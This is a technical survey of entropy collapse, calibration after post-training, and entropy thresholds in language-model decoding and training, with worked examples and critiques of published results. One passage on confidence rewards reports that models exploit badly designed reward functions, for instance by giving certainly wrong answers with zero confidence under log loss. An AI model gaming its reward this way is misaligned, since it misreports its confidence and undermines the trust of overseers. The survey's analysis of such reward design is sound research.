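This is positive up to q = 1, so the reward is highest when the model always picks A, even though A is right only 70% of the time. According to *SanSi* (2026), which presents a model for choosing among listed options, a reward of this kind trains the answer but not the probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) adds that such a reward encourages models to guess when they are uncertain.

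Preference training is often a form of reinforcement learning too, but the score comes from a model of which answers people prefer. Developers usually subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The distribution that maximizes the penalized score is proportional to the starting probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose the model starts at 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B. If β is 0.5, A ends at about 0.95, and if β is 0.1, it ends at practically 1. The penalty gives training a stopping point, but A's probability at that point need not match how often A is right.

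### One step of reinforcement learning

The basic policy-gradient method samples a token and works out its advantage, which is how much better its reward was than expected. It then changes the logit of every token v by

η × advantage × (s_v − p_v)

where η is the step size, p_v is the token's probability, and s_v is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others.

Suppose token A has a probability of 0.7 and token B has 0.3, which gives an entropy of 0.61 nats. If the model samples A with an advantage of +1, then with a step size η of 1, far larger than in real training, A's logit rises by 0.3 and B's falls by 0.3. The gap between the logits grows from 0.85 to 1.45, A's probability rises to 0.81, and the entropy falls to 0.49 nats.

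| Sampled token | Advantage | New probability of A | New entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| A | −1 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| B | +1 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| B | −1 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

Entropy falls when a training step shifts probability toward the likely token, either by rewarding that token or by penalising the unlikely one. It rises when the step shifts probability toward the unlikely token.

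Sampling A moves the gap by 0.6 and sampling B moves it by 1.4, but A is sampled with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If both tokens always had the same advantage, the moves would cancel on average, since 0.7 × 0.6 equals 0.3 × 1.4. For small steps, entropy therefore falls steadily only if likely tokens tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones. This is common in an already fairly competent model, because its most likely tokens are often the right ones.

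### Entropy collapse

Researchers call a rapid fall in entropy to a very low value "entropy collapse". In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied it by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

They trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that samples a group of answers to each question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

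The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 sampled answers per question. "Solved at least once" is the percentage of questions for which at least one of the 64 answers was right.

| Training | Entropy | Answers right (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, 2 updates | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
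| GRPO, 4 updates | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Only advantages of 0 or more | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Only advantages of 0 or less | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

The comparison with the untrained model is approximate because the value of 0.366 comes from 1,000 training prompts and the paper's results table gives no entropy for that model. Even so, plain GRPO clearly lowered entropy, and by a factor of about 20 with four updates per batch.

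Accuracy hardly depended on how far entropy fell. Models with entropies of 0.018 and 0.539 both answered 44% to 45% of questions correctly. However, the low-entropy models lost some variety. In the GRPO runs, the share of questions solved at least once fell from 74.4% to 71.3% as entropy fell from 0.118 to 0.018. The training data covered neither instruction following nor programming. After GRPO, the share solved at least once fell from 80% to 70–73% on an instruction-following test, but rose from 30% to 33–35% on a programming test.

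Part of the fall in entropy comes from clipping, a safeguard against large changes. GRPO divides each sampled token's new probability by its probability at the time of sampling. With the usual limits, it stops pushing the token's probability up once this ratio exceeds 1.2, or down once it falls below 0.8. A token that starts at 0.8 can therefore be pushed up to about 0.96, but one that starts at 0.01 only to about 0.012. Because the upper limit holds back promising but unlikely tokens, Clip-Higher raises it to 1.28. The lower limit has the opposite effect because it prevents further penalties on unlikely tokens.

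*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed both effects by switching off each clipping limit in turn. But clipping can't be the whole cause of the drop in entropy, because entropy still fell to 0.067 when Jin and colleagues removed both limits.

The two studies disagree about what else drives the collapse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy* attributes it to the suppression of wrong reasoning. Jin and colleagues attribute it to positive advantages, arguing that likely tokens are sampled most often, so rewards raise their probabilities most. The two-token example shows that frequent sampling is not enough on its own to explain the collapse, because unlikely tokens change more in probability when they are sampled. But the experiment by Jin and colleagues supports their explanation. Training only on advantages of zero or more gave the lowest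 entropy, while training only on advantages of zero or less gave the highest, well above the starting value, so penalties for wrong answers did not cause the collapse, at least in this model.

### Remedies, and whether collapse needs one

Most remedies change either the objective or the weight of particular tokens. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the model's entropy to the reward. The right multiple is hard to choose, so the adaptive version in the table increases it when entropy is below a target and decreases it otherwise. Clip-Cov limits updates for tokens that combine a high probability with a high advantage. STEER, from *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much each token's update will change the entropy and weights the token accordingly. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*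 (2026) also lists training only on high-entropy tokens and balancing right and wrong samples as remedies. According to *STARE* (2026), sampling at a higher temperature only delays the collapse.

Jin and colleagues' own method reduces the weight of positive advantages whenever entropy drops below 0.2. It reached 45.7% accuracy, less than a percentage point above plain GRPO. Ignoring a small random subset of the tokens with positive advantages did about as well as Clip-Cov (44.9% against 45.0%), so choosing tokens carefully improved accuracy very little in these tests.

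Low entropy is not always worth preventing. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy can fall because the model makes fewer errors, drops redundant wording, or loses useful alternative solutions. Only the last is clearly harmful, and average entropy doesn't show which one occurred. In the paper's comparison of methods, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies, while a related method, KL-Cov, kept entropy higher but did not reach the best accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report of practical experience with reinforcement learning, describes some low-entropy runs as "productive sharpening" and others in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated. It advises reading entropy together with validation results.

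### Repeated fine-tuning on a small dataset

Supervised fine-tuning can lower entropy just as drastically if it goes on long enough. In an extreme case called hyperfitting, researchers train a model on a small dataset until the training loss is close to zero. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, trained on 2,000 samples for 260 epochs (passes through the data) without weight decay.

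Some models had all their weights trained. Others were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. LoRA was applied either to all layers or to only the last five. Entropies in the table are in nats.

| Model | Before | Full training | LoRA, all layers | LoRA, last five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2.083 | 0.862 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.483 | 1.230 | 1.224 | 1.219 |
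| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2.583 | 1.608 | 1.176 | 1.125 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.191 | 0.792 | 0.909 | 0.893 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | – | 0.620 | 0.974 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | – | 0.733 | 1.219 |

Both LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended at a training loss of 0.014, but with very different entropies. This is possible because training loss measures the model only on the training texts, and two models that have memorised those equally well can still differ on other texts.

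The value of 1.219 needs checking, however, because it could be a copying error. In the last-five-layers run, this model's results are almost identical to those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of a different size, including the entropy, two measures of repetition and the agreement with the original model. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct shows the same pattern with different numbers, at nearly equal losses of 0.031 and 0.033, but in the three smaller models the choice of layers hardly affected entropy.

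Hyperfitting sharpens the distribution and also changes which token ranks first. After full training, TinyLlama's top token differed from the original model's at 43% of positions, and text made by always choosing the top token became much less repetitive. To show that sharpening alone couldn't explain the drop in repetition, Li and colleagues lowered the original model's temperature until its entropy matched. Its text stayed repetitive, but that was almost inevitable, because temperature doesn't change which token ranks first. The change in top tokens is therefore more informative than the temperature comparison.

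TinyLlama's perplexity on held-out text also rose above 10, which corresponds to a log loss of more than 2.3 nats, while its entropy was 0.86. The model's writing had improved, but it had become strongly overconfident by the standard of entropy calibration.

Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, tracked entropy while fine-tuning Mistral 7B Instruct to turn Singapore building regulations into outlines of Python programs. They trained it on 664 examples for 14 epochs. After epoch 4, entropy was high throughout the generated text. After epochs 8 and 10, it was moderate and stable. After epochs 12 and 14, it fell to nearly zero about 1,400 tokens into the output.

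The researchers counted the edits needed to turn each outline into the correct one. The epoch 12 model needed 24.4 on average, the best result from fine-tuning alone, compared with 29.2 for epoch 10. But when they trained each model further with GRPO, epoch 10 improved to 23.0 while epochs 12 and 14 hardly changed. This fits the way GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, since nearly identical answers get nearly identical rewards. Low entropy was therefore a sign that a model performed well but had little room to improve through reinforcement learning.

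Some of the late models' lead may come from memorisation, because the training and test sets shared some regulations and reference outlines.

### Calibration after post-training

Researchers measure entropy before and after training mainly in studies of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For instruction tuning and preference training, they more often report confidence.

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes reliability diagrams for the pretrained and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU. Each diagram covers the probabilities of all four options. The pretrained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, and post-training made calibration significantly worse. Greater knowledge probably doesn't explain the extra confidence, because the average score on a separate set of exams rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%. The diagrams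 cover one model and don't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

More recent models show the same problem. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) reports expected calibration errors on multiple-choice questions of 10.8% for the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, 16.7% for Qwen2.5-14B and 23.8% for Gemma-3-27B. Much of this error comes from the scale of the logits. Dividing them by a single temperature, fitted without using the correct answers, reduced the errors to 2.9%, 2.4% and 5.2%, respectively.

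They also compared post-trained models with their pretrained versions question by question. When both versions gave the same answer, their logit-lens predictions stayed similar through the layers, but the post-trained version was more confident at the final layer. When the answers differed, the predictions diverged sharply at some middle layer.

The questions with matching answers are especially useful because both versions have the same accuracy on them, so any rise in confidence there can't reflect a gain in accuracy. The rise could still be partly justified if the pretrained model was underconfident on those questions, which is possible because two versions are more likely to agree on easy ones.

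The evidence on calibration is less direct for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Jin and colleagues compared the average log probability per token in right and wrong answers. Before training, right answers had clearly higher values. GRPO raised the values for both and narrowed the gap between them. A bonus for low entropy strengthened this effect, and a bonus for high entropy weakened it.

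The smaller difference means the probabilities were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. This difference doesn't measure calibration. The rise in probability doesn't prove overconfidence, because the model's accuracy more than doubled during the same training.

### When lower entropy is justified

A fall in entropy after post-training does not by itself show that a model has become overconfident, though people often infer this. The model ends up overconfident only if its confidence rises more than its accuracy, or if it was already overconfident and its accuracy fails to catch up. Suppose a model's average confidence rises from 0.45 to 0.82 while its accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.80. Its entropy will normally be much lower after training, but the gap between confidence and accuracy has shrunk from 5 percentage points to 2.

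Two models with similarly sharp distributions can also differ widely in calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. This compares two different models, not one model before and after training.

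The inference is much safer for the GPT-4 diagrams, which compare confidence with accuracy directly, than for Jin and colleagues' GRPO runs, where entropy and accuracy both changed a lot. It is also safer for hyperfitting, where loss on new text rose as entropy fell.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a model toward calibrated probabilities instead of certainty. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward of c − p for each sampled option, where c is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the probability the model gave it. In the earlier example, A is right on 70% of questions and B on 30%. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9, the average reward is −0.2 for choosing A and +0.2 for choosing B, so training lowers A's probability. At 0.7, both averages are zero, so training no longer moves the probability on average.

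The general argument is short. The policy gradient is the average of the reward times the gradient of ln p. Since p × ∇ln p equals ∇p, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters,

Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ln p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²

The last sum is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes. It is a proper scoring rule, so its average is lowest when the probabilities are the true ones. Log loss also has this property, but a plain reward for right answers doesn't.

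*SanSi* compared a reward of this kind with supervised training in three pairs of runs. Accuracy was almost the same, averaging 71.7% with reinforcement learning and 72.0% without. Expected calibration error was lower with reinforcement learning in every pair, averaging 0.076 compared with 0.093. Three pairs are few, but they show that reinforcement learning can leave a model at least as well calibrated as supervised training. When the right option is known in advance, *Narrow Decision Models* recommends minimising the score directly, which avoids the noise of sampling.

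A model that reasons at length before answering can't easily list the probabilities of all possible answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore has the model write down its confidence as a number q along with the answer. The reward, known as RLCR, is

c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

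*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that log loss could reward models for deliberate errors because it has no upper limit. If log loss replaces the squared term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, receives 0. With the squared term, the same two answers receive 0.25 and 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

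*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. However, both methods train the model's stated confidence, not the spread of its next-token distribution. A model can learn to write "60%" with a final-layer entropy close to zero at each token of that number.

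## What a threshold such as 0.5 means and how thresholds are used

Many systems compare a model's entropy with a threshold to determine, for example, whether the model runs its remaining layers, tries another continuation or declines to answer. The meaning of a threshold such as 0.5 depends on the unit, the temperature and the number of tokens the entropy covers.

### Converting 0.5 into probabilities

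If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.5 nats means an 80/20 split and 0.5 bits means 89/11. A normalised entropy of 0.5 means half the maximum, so its value in nats depends on the number of options. Over four answer options it is 0.69 nats, the same as an even split between two of them. Over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens it is 5.88 nats, the same as an even split between about 358 tokens.

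| Meaning of 0.5 | Entropy in nats | Equally likely tokens with the same entropy | Lowest possible top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 nats | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Half the maximum for 4 options | 0.69 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Half the maximum for 20 tokens | 1.50 | 4.5 | 0.24 |
| Half the maximum for 128,000 tokens | 5.88 | 358 | 0.003 |

The third column is e^H, which needn't be a whole number.

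An entropy below 0.5 nats guarantees a top probability of at least 0.80, however large the vocabulary is. A weaker bound follows from the definition of entropy. Let m be the top probability. Entropy H is the probability-weighted average of −ln p_i, and none of these values is smaller than −ln m, so H is at least −ln m. If H is below 0.5, m must be above e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

Next, we split the entropy into the uncertainty about whether the top token comes next and the uncertainty about which other token comes if it doesn't:

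H = h(m) + (1 − m) × H_others

Here h(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) is the entropy of a two-way split, and H_others is the entropy of the other tokens after their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Since H_others is never negative, h(m) must also be below 0.5. As m rises from 0.5 to 1, h(m) falls steadily from 0.69 to 0 and passes 0.5 at about m = 0.80, so m must be above 0.80.

A high top probability does not guarantee low entropy. If one token has a probability of 0.90 and 1,000 others share the rest evenly, h(m) is 0.33 and the second term is 0.1 × ln 1,000, or 0.69. The entropy is therefore 1.02 nats, and a cut-off of 0.5 flags the prediction as uncertain. An 80/20 split between two tokens has a lower top probability, but its entropy is only about 0.5 nats, right at the cut-off. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the top probability must be about 0.97 or more to guarantee an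 entropy below 0.5 nats.

The same formula shows that merging several tokens into one can only lower the entropy. *Certain but not Probable?* merges the tokens an API doesn't show, and notes that its entropies are probably slightly too low as a result. A threshold chosen on full distributions will therefore flag slightly fewer positions on API data.

### Published cut-offs near 0.5

Sekar (2026), in *RKSC*, uses a cut-off of 0.50 nats to stop one model before its last layer. Su, Zhang and He (2025), in *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding*, include 0.5 among four possible cut-offs for rejecting a token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, use 0.672 to separate high-entropy tokens from the rest.

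| Study | Value | Models | Data used to set the value | How the value was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sekar | 0.50 | Mistral-7B | 30 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | Median entropy where it first stabilises |
| Su and colleagues | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 | Qwen2.5 7B with 32B or 72B | LIMO, a reasoning dataset | Candidate nearest to the mean of the top 5% of entropies |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.672 | Qwen3-8B at temperature 1 | Competition mathematics (AIME) | 80th percentile of over a million tokens |

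Sekar gives the entropy threshold in nats. The other two studies define entropy using "log" without a base. If all the probability were on two tokens, an entropy of 0.672 would mean a 60/40 split in nats but an 82/18 split in bits.

None of these studies justifies 0.5 as a general standard. Sekar's procedure produced 0.50 for one model and 8.0 for the other four. Su and colleagues chose their four candidate values to match those used to tune a rival method, where the numbers set the strength of an intervention rather than an entropy. They also round any measured value below 0.75 to 0.5.

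Other published thresholds look similar but apply to different quantities. *Improving Multi-candidate Speculative Decoding* (2024) applies a threshold of 0.4 to the predicted probability that a larger model will accept a token. *AutoAssumption* (2026) lists an "entropy threshold" of 0.3, but its test also includes a constant of 0.15, so the threshold may not correspond to an entropy of 0.3 nats.

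### Stopping at an early layer

A model can save time by stopping before its last layer if its prediction has already settled. Sekar's system, RKSC, applies this idea to checking answers. It generates eight attempts at a problem and then runs the model again to score them. During this verification run, it computes the entropy after every layer and stops at layer l if

l ≥ 2, H(l) < θ and |H(l) − H(l − 1)| < 3.0

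with entropies in nats. The last condition is meant to ensure that entropy has stopped changing. The value of θ is 0.50 for Mistral-7B and 8.0 for the two Falcon models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. An entropy of 8.0 nats equals an even spread over nearly 3,000 tokens, so falling below it is not a sign of confidence.

Sekar's formula multiplies each layer's vector by the unembedding matrix without the final normalisation that the logit lens includes. The entropy therefore depends on the vector's length, which may be one reason the models need such different thresholds.

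On 15 problems with Qwen2.5-7B, stopping early cut the verification run from 315 to 251 milliseconds, making it 1.26 times as fast. Runs stopped at layer 18.4 of 28 on average. RKSC's overall threefold speed-up also includes savings from sharing computation between attempts and from skipping verification when one attempt has a high average top probability. Across 1,000 problems, six answers differed from those of full verification, all because verification was skipped.

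However, the published rule doesn't fit these results. Sekar reports that Qwen's entropy was typically 7.41 nats after layer 4, a change of 0.81 from the layer before. That meets all three conditions, so a typical run should have stopped at layer 4. A limit of 3.0 nats is too loose to detect that entropy has settled. With a limit of 0.05, a typical run would exit at around layer 19, close to the reported average.

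The results on other datasets have a similar problem. The threshold of 8.0 stopped every run on GPQA but none on three easier datasets. Sekar attributes this to the easier datasets' lower entropy, but lower entropy is more likely to fall below 8.0, so the rule should have stopped runs on those datasets at least as often. The experiment shows that stopping at around layer 18 saves time, but not that the published thresholds cause the model to stop there.

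Even a correctly set limit on the change in entropy can miss a change in the prediction, because entropy stays the same if the top two tokens swap probabilities.

### Skipping layers

*ConfLayers* (Amer, Das and Kurdahi, 2026) uses entropy to decide which layers a model can skip while drafting text. The method is a form of self-speculative decoding, in which the model drafts a few tokens quickly with some layers switched off, then runs all its layers once to check those tokens together. A poor choice of layers should therefore slow generation but not change the text.

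For each layer, ConfLayers reads a distribution over K tokens with the unembedding matrix and computes

confidence = 1 − H / ln K

It then standardises these values by subtracting their average over all layers and dividing by their standard deviation. The method skips a layer if its standardised confidence is below

local mean − λ × local standard deviation

where "local" refers to a window of neighbouring layers. The window is larger in later layers and where confidence changes abruptly. Amer and colleagues choose λ between 0.25 and 0.5 for each model so that the method skips 40% to 60% of the layers.

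The method uses normalised entropy, but raw entropy with its sign reversed would select practically the same layers, because standardising cancels the division by ln K. The selection depends on whether a layer's entropy is high compared with that of its neighbours.

A model may still need a layer where entropy is high. Ali and colleagues found that skipping the layers where entropy rises most was especially harmful to Llama models. ConfLayers partly guards against skipping needed layers by testing each selection of layers to skip. It searches until the full model accepts an average of at least four drafted tokens per round or the search reaches its limit, then uses the best selection found.

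The table shows the speedup over generation without drafting, averaged over four tasks with 100 examples each. SWIFT is an earlier method that also chooses layers to skip during generation.

| Model | SWIFT | ConfLayers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.24 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.21 | 1.31 |

Fixed windows worked much less consistently. On mathematics problems, windows of 10 and 20 layers both slowed Llama-2-13B to less than 0.9 times the speed of ordinary generation. On the 70B model, the same windows gave speed-ups of 1.2 and 1.5. Amer and colleagues conclude that the adaptive window is better than both, but it reached a speed-up of only 1.34 on that model and task in their main results, which is below the 1.5 from a fixed window. The evidence supports choosing a window for each model more clearly than it supports this formula.

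The check on text quality is also unconvincing. The researchers say the output matches that of ordinary generation, but they report a word-pair overlap (ROUGE-2) of only 0.03 to 0.06 for two specialised models. Identical texts would score 1, so either the texts differed or the score compares something else.

### Ending a draft

In ordinary speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large target model checks them all in one run. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the target model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. Once it rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft. Longer drafts can therefore reduce the number of target model runs, but they waste computation when many of their tokens are discarded.

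According to *DLoop* (2026), some systems end a draft when the top probability is too low, and others, such as SVIP and AdaEDL, when the draft model's entropy is too high. Agrawal, Jeon and Lee (2024), in *AdaEDL*, estimate the chance of acceptance from the entropy H and stop when

1 − √(0.2 × H) < λ

An entropy of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.68, so if λ is 0.68, the rule stops the draft when entropy exceeds 0.5. If λ is 0.5, the entropy cut-off is 1.25.

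Agrawal and colleagues call the left-hand side an approximate lower bound on the acceptance rate, but no function of the draft's entropy alone can be a true lower bound. Suppose the draft model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.99 and "Paris" 0.01, and the target model reverses these probabilities. The draft's entropy is only 0.06 nats, so the formula estimates an acceptance rate of 0.89, although the true rate is 0.02.

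AdaEDL adjusts λ after every round. If the running acceptance rate is below 0.9, λ rises, which makes drafts shorter. Otherwise it falls, unless the model has already accepted a draft of the maximum length. With the published settings, each adjustment is 0.001, so it takes 100 rounds to move λ by 0.1. This helps explain why the starting value still affected the results, especially since many outputs were short.

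The researchers measured tokens per second with Llama2-7B as the target model and maximum draft lengths of 3, 7 and 16. The table shows each method's best result over the three lengths.

| Task | No drafting | Fixed length | Top-probability rule | AdaEDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 25.7 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 56.9 |
| Creative writing | 29.0 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| Translation | 29.8 | 40.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 |

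Agrawal and colleagues report gains of 10% to 57% over drafts of fixed length. The gains in this table are between 4% and 11% over the best fixed length for each task. Entropy was clearly better than top probability for summaries but hardly better for the other two tasks.

SVIP has produced gains of a similar size. *Draft Model Knows When to Stop* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports speed-ups of up to 17% in long conversations and 22% for a reasoning model, compared with fixed-length drafts.

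Entropy can also adjust the acceptance test itself. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) describes the rule in two systems called Medusa and Hydra, which accept a token y if

p(y) > min(ε, δ × e^(−H))

where H is the target model's entropy and ε and δ are constants. Since e^(−H) is one divided by the equivalent number of equally likely tokens, the test becomes easier to pass as the distribution flattens. With an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.3, for example, a token needs a probability of 0.1 at an entropy of 0.5 nats but only 0.04 at 2 nats. This avoids a sudden switch at one entropy value, but the text no longer follows the target model's exact distribution.

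### Intervening at uncertain tokens

Su and colleagues' method, EASD, uses entropy to reject drafted tokens when the draft and target models might both be wrong. If both models' entropies exceed the cut-off and the models share at least four of their five most probable tokens, EASD sets the drafted token's probability to zero and samples from the remaining tokens. The reasoning is that related models can make the same mistake, so agreement between two uncertain models is weak evidence that a token is right.

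The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of mathematics and science questions. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters wrote the drafts. The last column shows results for a version of EASD that uses only the target model's entropy.

| Target model | Target alone | Ordinary drafting | EASD | Target entropy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.35 | 48.61 | 52.89 | 49.36 |
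| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.34 | 49.31 | 52.12 | 49.53 |

EASD was slightly slower than ordinary drafting, at about 17 tokens per second compared with 18 with the 32B target. A threshold on the target model's entropy alone brought no benefit, so any gain came from combining it with the draft model's entropy and the overlap.

Some of the gain may be noise. At a temperature of zero, ordinary speculative decoding should reproduce the target model's answers. But the 32B model scored 46.0% on GPQA alone and 49.5% with ordinary speculative decoding. If both ran at zero, as the paper's settings imply, scores can differ by several points without any entropy rule.

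Su and colleagues also tried cut-offs of 1, 1.5 and 2, but not 0.5. When EASD intervened on more than about 1% of tokens, raising the cut-off usually improved accuracy. At 0.5, EASD would intervene more often than at any of the cut-offs they tested.

Wang and colleagues used different temperatures for tokens with entropy above and below 0.672. Lowering the temperature of high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy on competition problems much more than lowering that of low-entropy tokens. Raising the temperature of low-entropy tokens could produce nonsense, and raising that of high-entropy tokens worked much better. High-entropy tokens were often words such as "however" and "suppose", which can take the reasoning in a new direction, while low-entropy tokens often completed a word or formula.

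*Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) also intervenes at high-entropy tokens, using a cut-off that adapts during generation. The most frequent of these tokens included "so", "but", "perhaps" and "the". The paper argues that these words steer the reasoning, which is plausible for "but" and less so for "the". Some high-entropy positions probably involve only a choice of wording, and extra computation there is unlikely to correct an error.

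### Retrieving information and abstaining

A system could also search for documents or decline to answer whenever entropy exceeds a threshold. This works only if entropy rises when the model lacks information.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers trained a model to recognise questions with missing information and decline to answer them. On these questions, the model's average token entropy was substantially higher than that of the base model or a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In one geometry problem, the models that didn't abstain assumed the missing facts and continued with low entropy.

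An entropy cut-off for abstaining would be least likely to stop the models that most need to abstain, which are those that confidently invent facts. The researchers didn't test such a cut-off. A rule that triggers a search when entropy is high would have the same weakness. The researchers interpret the trained model's higher entropy as awareness of uncertainty, but the wording of an explanation of what is missing may simply be harder to predict than that of an attempted solution.

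### Selecting tokens for training

In reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues updated the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. This raised the Qwen3 32B base model's accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025, compared with training on all tokens. The 14B model gained about 5 points, while the 8B model did about as well as with all tokens. Training on the other 80% made results much worse.

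They also tried 10% and 50%, and 20% worked best. This supports selecting a percentage of tokens rather than using a fixed entropy cut-off. In the Qwen3-8B data that gave the 0.672 cut-off, about half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have selected between 20% and 50% of all tokens.

Tokens that matter little for reasoning can also have high entropy. *ARES* (2025) counts a token as high-entropy only if its entropy is above the 95th percentile of its batch and the token belongs to a fixed list of words that signal a step in reasoning. The list excludes digits, for example.

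Other training methods target low entropy. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) trains a coding agent by penalising its lowest-entropy turns, on the theory that these contribute little. Raising the percentile cutoff, so that more turns were penalised, saved tokens but reduced the share of problems the agent solved. When the highest-entropy fifth of turns was penalised instead, the agent solved 36.0% of problems, slightly less than the 36.8% it solved when a random fifth was penalised, and used more tokens. Both variants did worse than the default of penalising the lowest-entropy turns.

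### Why a fixed value doesn't transfer

Models differ in logit scale and vocabulary size, so the same cut-off can be strict for one and loose for another. In Sekar's typical run, Qwen2.5-7B still had an entropy of 1.04 nats at its last layer, so the cut-off of 0.50 used for Mistral would never have stopped it.

A suitable threshold also depends on the task and the position in the text. *TapOut* (2025) found that, at tokens the target model accepted, the entropy of a small Llama-3 draft model was clearly lower for programming prompts than for others and fell as the text went on. A threshold that suits the start of an essay may therefore rarely be reached in the middle of a program. *TapOut* instead switches between stopping rules during use, based on how well each has worked. Entropy also varies from one token to the next. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that models often have high entropy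 after a full stop, where the next word is naturally less predictable.

Temperature changes the meaning of a cut-off even for a single prediction. An 80/20 split at a temperature of 1 has an entropy of 0.50 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the same logits give a 94/6 split with an entropy of 0.22 nats, and at a temperature of 2 they give a 67/33 split with an entropy of 0.64 nats.

As a model trains, a fixed entropy cut-off can select more or fewer tokens, depending on its level. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) warns that a fixed cut-off can stop selecting tokens as the model becomes more confident. In the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), average entropy fell during reinforcement learning, but the small share of tokens with entropy above 6.8 increased. A cut-off near the initial average would therefore have selected fewer tokens as training went on, while one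 at 6.8 would have selected more.

### Choosing a threshold

The most direct way to choose a threshold is to try several values on held-out data and keep the one that gives the best accuracy or speed. This requires data that resemble the intended use, and a new test whenever the model, prompt or temperature changes. To set their entropy cut-offs, Sekar and Su et al. instead measured how entropies were distributed on held-out problems. This shows which entropies are unusually high or low for a model, but not at which entropies it makes errors.

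A quantile threshold selects a fixed share of tokens, such as the top 10% by entropy. Changing the unit or normalising entropy doesn't affect which tokens are selected, because neither changes the order of the values. But temperature can change the order. At a temperature of 1, the earlier distribution, with 0.90 on one token and the rest spread over 1,000 others, has a higher entropy than a 60/40 split (1.02 compared with 0.67 nats). At a temperature of 0.5, its entropy is almost zero, while that of the 60/40 split is 0.62 nats.

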